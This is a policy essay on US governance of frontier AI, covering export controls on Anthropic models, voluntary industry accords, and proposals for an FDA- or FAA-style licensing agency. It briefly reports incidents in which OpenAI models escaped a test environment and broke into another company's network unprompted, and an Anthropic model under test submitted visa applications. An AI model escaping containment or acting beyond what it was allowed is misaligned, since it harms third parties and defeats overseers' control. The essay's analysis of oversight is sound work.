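Presidents have acted sooner than legislators, but their actions have not lasted. Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), the department began requiring the reports no later than January 29, 2024. Earlier presidents had mostly used this power for one-time surveys of an industry, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. The department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finished it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the first binding federal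 requirement on frontier developers after less than a year.

Trump came to office promising fewer rules. His administration changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. Trump's June 2 order set up a voluntary plan for the government to test such models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, and says it creates substantial machinery despite being voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the plan has gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

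Ten days later, on June 12, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before it could give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.

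Five Democratic senators described what happened next in a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released in August. The government and the company negotiated in private for eighteen days. On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The department did not at first disclose the security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak.

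Also on June 26, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government, instead of releasing the model to the public as planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it did so at the government's request, and Altman's message to users, which began "Bad news". On July 8, twelve days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

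In late September, the administration again relied on promises from AI companies. Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. In its first action, the task force responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately correct any such behavior. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

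The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that first meeting, according to a White House account.

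On December 3 the White House published dates for the September promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by December 31 they would each hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois requires them, but only the Illinois deadline is legally binding.

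### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The administration sets the standard through a secret testing process, helps choose who gets early access and influences when the public gets the model. The think tank argues that no single step creates a license, but a company that saw Anthropic lose its two best models in an afternoon will treat the next request as an order. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it, so other developers cannot tell what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

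The June 12 letter imposed licensing in the strict sense, since Anthropic could not lawfully give foreigners access without a license. OpenAI, however, delayed GPT-5.6 by agreeing to a request. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI felt it had little choice, but one company's cooperation over twelve days is weak evidence of a whole licensing system. The president's order also disclaims mandatory licensing. The secrecy makes the question hard to settle, which is a strong reason to object to the secrecy.

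The legal basis for the letter is also shaky. Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology that matters to national security. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter cited a power over "emerging and foundational technologies" and a department regulation meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a license for something the general rules allow. According to Just Security, the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines to China.

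It is unclear what the company exports when a foreigner uses its chatbot. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models rather than their answers, and that the department has said potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The department might have had a stronger case if it had added the models to its public list of controlled items.

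The controls ended after eighteen days, so no court has had to decide the matter. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department did not have to publish a draft or take comments, and companies have few grounds to sue. The exemption lets the department act quickly, but it also removes most of the checks that Congress normally places on a regulator.

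Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving every American user, including criminals. The regulations also generally do not cover software that anyone can obtain freely, as Bullock and colleagues explained two years earlier, so the government could not easily use them against a developer that publishes a model's weights for download. Bullock and colleagues surveyed the existing powers and concluded that these powers could support parts of a licensing regime but not a complete one. The events of June 2026 support this conclusion, although they also show that one of the parts is enough to take a leading model off the market.

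Lawmakers of both parties objected mainly to the lack of criteria. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what legal authority he had for the letter and what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" he had applied, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, sponsored the House bill on the federal testing center. The five senators asked how the government would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether a company could present evidence or appeal.

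The senators also warned that unpredictable controls would push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 letter. A share price reflects investors' expectations, so this is weak evidence that customers switched, but the concern is reasonable for a business that has to choose a supplier for several years.

The senators wanted the government to act. They cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. They proposed a statute, which the executive branch cannot enact. The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional veto.

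A government that relies on powers borrowed from older laws can act quickly, but it may also lose those powers quickly. Radio is a close precedent. Herbert Hoover's system of assigning frequencies collapsed within months of the 1926 ruling that he could not enforce it, and Congress had to replace it. The administration's approach to AI could collapse in the same way if a court rules that chatbot access is not an export.

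### Is Congress late?

Congress is not yet late by the standards of earlier technologies. In the earlier table, the median lag between first commercial use and the first law was 31 years. At that pace, a frontier safety law would arrive in 2053. At the pace of radio, the fastest of the privately developed technologies, it would arrive in 2035. But the lag for AI is "censored", meaning that it is at least four years and its final length is unknown.

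As with the car, the length of the lag depends on the starting point. If the count starts in 1956, when researchers named artificial intelligence at a Dartmouth College workshop, AI has gone 70 years without a federal safety law, exactly as long as the car did. Other starting points give much shorter lags. One of the earliest American deaths that a family's lawsuit blamed on a chatbot occurred in November 2023, about three years ago. The clearest warning to legislators about hacking came with Mythos, eight months ago. The shorter lags are a fairer measure of how Congress reacts to evidence of catastrophic risk.

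AI, however, reached far more people far sooner than the car did. Four years after the Duryea brothers sold their first cars, Americans owned about 8,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users worldwide less than three years after its release. A slow legislature can do little harm while a technology has few users, but AI never had such a period. By 1930, though, cars were killing about 31,000 Americans a year, and AI has done no comparable harm so far. Wide use makes a future failure more harmful, but it does not show that one has already happened.

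Supporters of a new agency often say that measuring in calendar years makes Congress's response look faster than it is, because AI develops so fast. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and a new generation of cars every five years, then eight generations of models have passed since ChatGPT, equivalent to 40 years of cars. This conversion is useful for judging rules that depend on the details of the product, but much less useful for judging harm, since people live through years rather than product generations and a new model does not always bring a new danger.

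The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in California's law will make as much sense for a model released in 2030 as for one released in 2026, but the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will become outdated. If the largest models use four times as much computation each year, in four years they will use 256 times as much, and a model that barely qualifies today will be tiny by comparison. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty of setting a threshold that doesn't cover harmless models. California's law uses a revenue test to exempt small companies from its strictest rules. It also requires a state department to recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

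Decisions about individual models have to fit within a product cycle. The executive branch resolved the case of Mythos and Fable in eighteen days and cleared GPT-5.6 in twelve, so the government can review a model in a small part of a six-month cycle. Congress could never work at that speed, but it needs to act quickly only once, provided that the law it passes gives someone else the power to revise the details.

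## The argument for a dedicated agency

Lawyers, executives and legislators have proposed various forms of an agency with that power since 2014. Early proposals dealt mostly with robots and driverless cars. Later ones deal with general-purpose models that might help someone build a weapon, and most would give the government much more control.

### From a robotics commission to a safety review office

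In 2014 the law professor Ryan Calo, in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, proposed a small group of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, courts and legislators. He argued that it was needed because officials kept making mistakes about technology they did not understand. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars, for example, defined them so broadly that it covered many ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and the state had to replace the definition. When drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lacked the software expertise to investigate and borrowed engineers from NASA.

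Calo thought it was much too early for an agency with enforcement powers. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* questioned whether an advisory body would stay advisory, and Calo himself described the commission as the "kernel" of an agency that might later regulate.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems but could not ban them. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence to win damages. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Scherer chose this design because specialists are better than juries at judging whether a technology is safe in general, while courts are better at finding out what happened in a particular accident.

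In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed barring companies from selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt argued that these algorithms resemble drugs because even their makers cannot fully predict or explain what they will do.

The idea reached Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. He also wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts to audit the results. He told senators that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, but that much more powerful future models would.

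Many others made similar proposals that year. *Approval Regulation for Frontier AI* (2024) cites one institute's call for models to be "safe before sale". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that proposes requiring a license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model bill that would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The bill would have required separate permits for owning large amounts of AI hardware, training a model, holding its weights and releasing it. The group wanted control at every stage because a model could become dangerous before anyone released it. The bill would also have given the government emergency powers to stop a project.

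Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led a narrower proposal, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks. A developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have had to run the office's tests and submit the results. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not reduced these risks enough. Romney's reason was national security, and the bill did not cover bias, privacy or false information. He introduced it in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a vote.

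In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would then use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress, so that lawmakers would have evidence before deciding how to regulate.

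These proposals need different amounts of argument. An advisory body like Calo's is worth having if officials lack expertise. An agency that can block the release of a model needs all of the following premises:

1. Frontier models can cause harm that liability and markets will not prevent.
2. Review before release would catch enough of that harm.
3. Existing agencies lack the legal remit or the skill to do the job.
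4. A standing agency can adapt faster than Congress.
5. The benefits exceed the costs of delay and of a more concentrated industry.
6. Waiting for a disaster, as Congress did with cars and drugs, is unacceptable for AI.

### Premise 1: liability and markets will not prevent the harm

Tutt gives three reasons why a lawsuit over an algorithm may fail. Courts know what a careless driver is but have no settled idea of a careless algorithm. It may be impossible to tell whether a bad decision came from a programming error, faulty training data or bad luck. And if one company writes the code, another supplies the data and a third adapts the product, a court may not know which of them should pay. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* adds that some of the harms are still only risks, which traditional liability law handles badly.

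Even a perfect court could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. It would therefore lose money by spending $100 million a year to remove the risk, even though this would prevent five times as much expected harm. The strict liability that Scherer proposes has the same weakness.

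Congress could require developers to buy insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover the worst cases. In 1957, insurers offered only $60 million of coverage per nuclear reactor. Congress had to promise up to $500 million more from the government, and capped what victims could claim.

Lyons (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, replies in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that markets have already worked. Anthropic found the hacking abilities of its Mythos model through its own tests, held the model back from the public, and gave a few companies access so they could repair their defenses, though no law required it to. Lyons argues that companies know their own models best and have reputations to protect, and that lawsuits will strengthen those incentives.

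Anthropic's restraint with Mythos was one developer's decision about one model, and it did not bind any other company that built a similar one. Reputation also restrains a company less when it is desperate for customers or has little to lose. Steamboat owners had strong commercial reasons to avoid explosions, and the 1838 act made it easier for victims to sue, yet boats kept exploding until inspectors began to test boilers. The historical record supports the premise that reputation and liability are not enough for dangerous products in general. It is weaker evidence of how much harm AI could cause, which determines how much it matters that a bankrupt company cannot fully compensate its victims.

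### Premise 2: review before release would catch enough

Review is most useful when a cheap test exists and the seller has not run it. A simple toxicity test would have shown that the sulfanilamide elixir of 1937 was poisonous, and the pressure tests required from 1852 exposed weak boilers.

Outside review can also help when a company has done its own tests. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* notes that the FDA analyzes the data companies submit and sometimes disagrees with their conclusions. Unlike a government reviewer, a developer that loses revenue with every week of delay has a reason to read ambiguous results favorably.

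Lyons objects that AI models differ from drugs, whose chemistry is fixed and whose risks, however complex, can be measured. A language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and its developers still cannot stop it from occasionally inventing facts. If they cannot predict such failures, Lyons argues, a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security.

Tutt had partly answered this nine years earlier. Drugs also have effects their makers don't expect: Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease, and the hair-loss treatment Rogaine began as a medicine for high blood pressure. The FDA does not need to predict everything a drug will do, because it relies on trials in patients.

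The comparison with FDA drug approval fails when people deliberately misuse the product. Patients in a drug trial roughly resemble those who will later take the drug, but testers of an AI model have to anticipate attackers who may try thousands of requests until one works. The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

Romney's bill dealt with the second difficulty by narrowing the question testers had to answer. The office would estimate how well someone could create a biological or other weapon without the model, and the developer would then run the office's tests to see whether the model made it easier. A model that produced false quotations could still pass, so Lyons's point about false facts would not matter. Testers might not be able to answer even this narrower question reliably.

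Review before release also misses anything that happens earlier. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they escaped in July 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 proposal by Verma, Salha and other Dartmouth students, would certify models for release but leave development unregulated to avoid slowing research. The Center for AI Policy's bill covered training as well, which would catch more problems but require officials to supervise experiments whose results nobody knows yet.

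History supports review where inspectors have a test that predicts the danger. It cannot show that such a test exists for frontier models.

### Premise 3: existing agencies lack the remit or the skill

Each federal agency that deals with AI handles one kind of product or problem. As Verma and colleagues describe, the FDA covers AI in medical devices, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers deceptive or unfair business practices, and NIST can publish guidance but cannot enforce it. None of them is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a nerve agent.

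Tutt adds that one algorithm might both drive a car and fly an airplane, and two agencies could then regulate it in conflicting ways. He borrows from the case that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren made for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before Congress created it. They argued that bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the FTC was interested but lacked the power. Oversight of AI is similarly split. The Commerce Department's testing center studies dangerous abilities but cannot restrict a model, and when the department restricted two models in June 2026, it had to use an export law.

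At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for using existing regulators. She wanted strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than for the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons replied that these regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

Booker used the example of cars and named three federal agencies that regulate them: NHTSA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency for commercial trucks. The example supports a federal role, but only weakly supports a single AI agency, since none of the three regulates everything about cars. Romney's office would also have depended on other agencies. The bill required it to coordinate with eight named agencies, partly because the government's knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons is spread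 among them.

A new agency would not automatically have the skills the old ones lack. Scherer warns that when a technology is young, the few people who understand it can earn more in private companies. The field also changes so fast that experts on today's systems may misjudge the next ones. Romney's bill would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service pay rules, which would help it recruit experts but would not keep their knowledge from going out of date.

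An agency's approval should not prevent people from suing, because even the best experts can miss things. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for the Toyota accidents. Two years later, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert working for the victims studied the source code and testified that a fault in it could have caused the car to accelerate. The expert may have been wrong, but the lawsuit gave an outsider time and access that most critics of a regulator's finding never get.

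A statute could close the gap in legal authority by giving the new powers to the existing testing center, so the gap is a stronger argument for a mandate and a budget than for a new organization.

### Premise 4: an agency can adapt faster than Congress

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman in 2023 whether the answer was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and joked that this should be easy to create. The evidence on speed is less favorable to agencies than Graham implied.

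In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 major rules at four agencies. The rules took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard. The table compares these times with those of several statutes, counting from when officials or legislators began work or were ordered to act.

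| Change | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | President Wilson's bill | 7 years |
| Drug safety law, 1938 | The FDA's request | 5 years |
| Car safety law, 1966 | First House hearings | 10 years |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | First introduction | 11 months |
| 16 rules in the GAO's 2009 study | Start of work | About 4 years on average |
| Workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work | More than 7 years on average |
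| Rear visibility rule for cars, 2014 | Congress's order | 6 years |
| Pauses in share trading, 2010 | The "flash crash" | 5 weeks |

Agencies are not obviously faster by this measure, though the comparison favors Congress. The table includes only bills that passed, and most bills never do. The GAO also chose major rules, which take longer than routine ones. Jason and Susan Yackee, who studied a much larger sample of federal rules in 2010, found little evidence that procedure slows most of them. But rules for frontier models would probably be as contested as the airbag rule, which took 28 years to put airbags in every new car.

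Scherer blames the rulemaking procedure, which requires public comments, a cost-benefit analysis and approval from a White House office. By the time a rule takes effect, the product it regulates may be obsolete or may already have caused harm. Caputo argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that courts and Congress added such procedures to keep expert agencies accountable, and that the accumulated requirements have made government less effective.

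Supporters of an agency have proposed ways to speed up its rulemaking. Scherer would let changes to the testing rules take effect immediately, followed by public comments and a vote to confirm them. The Center for AI Policy's bill shortened the comment period and made it easier to tighten a rule than to relax one. The second provision would help if models became more dangerous than expected, but would make it hard to correct a rule that proved too strict.

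An agency gains much more speed from deciding individual cases than from writing general rules. It can approve a drug or ground an airplane without writing a new rule each time, and Romney's bill gave the office 90 days to decide on a model. The historical record therefore supports the premise that an agency is faster for decisions about particular products, but only weakly for general rules. To gain that speed, Congress would have to write a broad standard, such as "insufficiently mitigated" risk, and trust officials to apply it.

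### Premise 5: the benefits exceed the costs

When a review delays a model's release, the public loses whatever it would have gained from having the model sooner. The review is worthwhile if that loss is smaller than *p* × *q* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw its developer missed or ignored, *q* is the chance that the review catches it, and *H* is the harm the flaw would cause.

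Suppose delaying a model for review costs $5 billion and the review catches half of harmful flaws. If a flaw would cause $1 trillion of harm, the review is worthwhile when more than 1 percent of models have one. If the harm would be only $5 billion, the review would cost more than it saved even if every model were flawed. Much of the disagreement about licensing is therefore about how bad the worst case is.

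Review may also have benefits that this calculation leaves out. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that the 1938 drug law built public trust in medicines. Airlines wanted federal rules in the 1920s to build similar trust in flying. Trust seems less of an obstacle for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people used without government approval. A hospital or a power company might value a certificate more.

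Critics put more weight on the drawbacks of such an agency. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the FDA delays drugs that would save lives and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has regulated its industry "to near death".

### What drug approval cost

Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Sam Peltzman, who later wrote the best-known study against car safety standards, estimated in 1973 that the law had caused nearly all of this drop. He calculated that the law's cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs, even after subtracting the money they no longer wasted on useless ones.

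Other economists thought Peltzman blamed the law for too much. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without such a law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were milder. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

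Some of the missing drugs would not have worked. The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 were effective. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, about 30 percent, ineffective.

Reason also complains that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach patients. Most of that time goes on laboratory work and clinical trials, many of which a careful company would run anyway. The FDA's own review now usually takes about a year or less. Reviews took more than twice as long in the 1980s, but they sped up after Congress let the agency charge companies fees in 1992 and hire more reviewers.

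Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. At most, 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. This supports Reason's claim that slow approval can kill more people than it protects. But Congress sped up approval by paying for more reviewers, while still requiring drugs to be safe and effective. An AI agency with as few staff as the present testing center would probably repeat the FDA's earlier delays.

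### What nuclear licensing cost

American utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, including every one ordered between 1975 and 1978. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled reactor construction costs, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. The cheapest reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Reactors that were still unfinished when one at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979 cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

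Regulators caused some of this increase by changing safety requirements during construction, which forced companies to redo finished work. But costs had begun to rise before Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when the same agency both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Growth in electricity demand also fell by more than half after 1973, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. They attributed part of the overall problem to safety rules and part to falling productivity on building sites.

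More recent projects show both sides. In 2012 the commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, mostly because of construction problems after licensing. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million to develop its first design and prepare its application for certification. The commission's staff took about three and a half years to review the application, and the agency took more than two further years to issue the rule certifying the design.

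Having fewer reactors did a lot of harm. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971, mainly by replacing coal, which pollutes the air. The benefit of strict regulation is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

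The records of drug and reactor approval both show that approval can be expensive, and that most of the damage comes from long, unpredictable processes. A 90-day review of an AI model would be far shorter than a drug trial or reactor licensing. But if developers replace their best models every six months, 90 days is half the time a model spends as its developer's best, while a one-year review is a small part of a drug's life on the market. Some of the review could overlap with the developer's own testing. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it.

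### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Lyons argues that established companies can afford approval more easily than startups can, and that this may explain why some established companies ask for it. At the 2023 hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus supported an FDA-style review but also warned that a few large companies might capture the regulator. The AI Now Institute fears "check-box certification", in which companies satisfy a formal procedure and then use the certificate to deflect other enforcement.

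Drug regulation gives this objection some support. In a 1990 study, Thomas found that FDA regulation greatly reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. Large ones suffered much less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

Altman's motives are harder to judge. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, but in 2026 OpenAI again asked for mandatory testing. If OpenAI had supported licensing only to protect itself, its position should have changed less. Even if its motives were selfish, the policy could still be good.

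Most proposals try to protect small companies with a threshold based on the computation used in training. A review that costs a developer $5 million adds 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but 50 percent to the cost of one that took $10 million. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would exempt the cheaper model. At the 2023 hearing, Altman said he did not want to hold back startups, individual researchers or open-source developers below such a threshold.

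A threshold helps a company less if it is trying to catch up with the leaders, because the company has to exceed the threshold to compete. It also does little to help developers who publish their model weights. They cannot withdraw a model after a mistake, so a cautious agency would have good reason to treat them more strictly than companies that keep control of their weights. An agency could reduce these burdens with fixed deadlines, public standards and lower fees for new entrants, but probably could not remove them.

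The historical record does not show whether the fifth premise is true. It provides reasonable estimates of the losses from slow approval, but its benefit depends on the probability and size of harms that AI has not yet caused.

### Premise 6: waiting for a disaster is unacceptable

Congress has usually strengthened safety laws after people died. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, a blog post that preceded the longer article, Tutt (2016) points out that the FDA gained its powers after several tragedies and urges Congress to think about algorithms before they cause one. In the article, Tutt adds that a fast-moving technology may go quickly from "too soon" to regulate to "too late." Coons similarly argued in 2023 that Congress had been late to regulate social media and must not be as late with AI.

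The argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. If AI mostly causes frequent accidents of moderate size, Congress can learn from the first ones, as it eventually did with cars. But Congress may learn too late if the first serious accident could kill millions of people, or if the dangerous model is publicly downloadable and can't be recalled.

Opponents answer that legislators who act before a disaster have to guess what it will be. Parliament wrote Britain's red flag law for steam engines, for example, and it later held back gasoline cars. In 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically anyway. In 2014, Calo advised building expertise first. If Congress had created a strict licensing agency then, it would probably have designed the law around drones and household robots.

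Congress can also act after a warning but before a disaster. Mythos and the July 2026 escape were such warnings. Neither killed anyone, but both gave legislators more definite evidence than a forecast. A law that begins with compulsory testing and reporting, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, would collect more such evidence and leave the permanent rules to be decided later.

Nuclear power is the only one of the seven earlier technologies for which Congress passed a general law before the first death in the table, and by then legislators had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The histories of cars, drugs and steamboats show how many people can die while Congress waits, but in each case the country could still pass a better law afterwards. These histories can't show whether that would be true of AI. Scherer wrote in 2016 that a process as strict as the FDA's might be necessary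 if AI poses a catastrophic risk. Tests of what AI models can do are better evidence of whether it does than the history of earlier technologies.

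## What certifying an AI model would involve

To certify a frontier model, an agency would have to decide when to examine it, what evidence to demand and how much risk to accept. The FDA, the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) each settled these questions long ago for the products they regulate, and most schemes for approving AI models borrow from at least one of these agencies.

### How the FDA approves a drug

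Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its animal studies, its manufacturing details and its plans for the trials. The agency has 30 days to object. The trials then expose more and more people to the drug, as the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
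| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefits and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Confirm the benefit, find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, based on multiplying the figures in the last column. Many of the failures show up when at most a few hundred people have taken the drug.

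The company then submits all its studies, including the unfavorable ones. Reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or hidden data, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. The FDA negotiates the label with the company and approves the drug for a stated use, but doctors may legally prescribe it for other uses.

The FDA can change how much evidence it requires without a new law. For decades it usually asked for two large trials. In February 2026 it made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default, an approach the statute had allowed since 1997, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*.

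### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA approves the design of an aircraft separately from its manufacture. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency and the company first agree on a "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet. The rules can be very specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner that loses an engine during takeoff must still be able to climb at a gradient of 1.2 percent once it reaches 400 feet.

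If a design has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. The Airbus A380 needed 32, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models in much the same way. The company then plans a test, analysis or simulation for each rule, and the FAA checks the plan, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests. If the design passes, it receives a type certificate.

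To make copies, the company also needs a production certificate, which it gets after the FAA audits its factory and quality controls. It can then get an airworthiness certificate for each new plane without proving the design again, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. The agency can revoke a plane's airworthiness certificate if the plane no longer matches its approved design or is unfit to fly.

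### How the NRC licenses a reactor

The NRC's traditional process requires a company to get a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and then an operating license to run it. To get the permit, the company submits a safety analysis that describes the site, the design, possible accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff and an independent committee review the analysis, and a licensing board holds a public hearing. The operating license requires a second analysis of the finished design.

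A company could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get the operating license. In 1989 the NRC added a combined license, which lists in advance the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass. It can also certify a standard design for 15 years, so that later applicants don't have to argue the same questions again, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The NRC (2026) added a third route in March, which relies more on risk analysis and is meant to be faster.

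### Where the gates would fall in a model's life

The table pairs each stage of an AI model's life with its nearest equivalent in the three systems.

| AI model | Drug | Aircraft | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Permission to start human trials | Agreed certification basis | Construction permit |
| Trained model | Trial results | Type certificate | Final safety analysis |
| Internal use | Small early trials | Test flights | Low-power testing |
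| Public release | Approval and label | Production and airworthiness certificates | Operating license |
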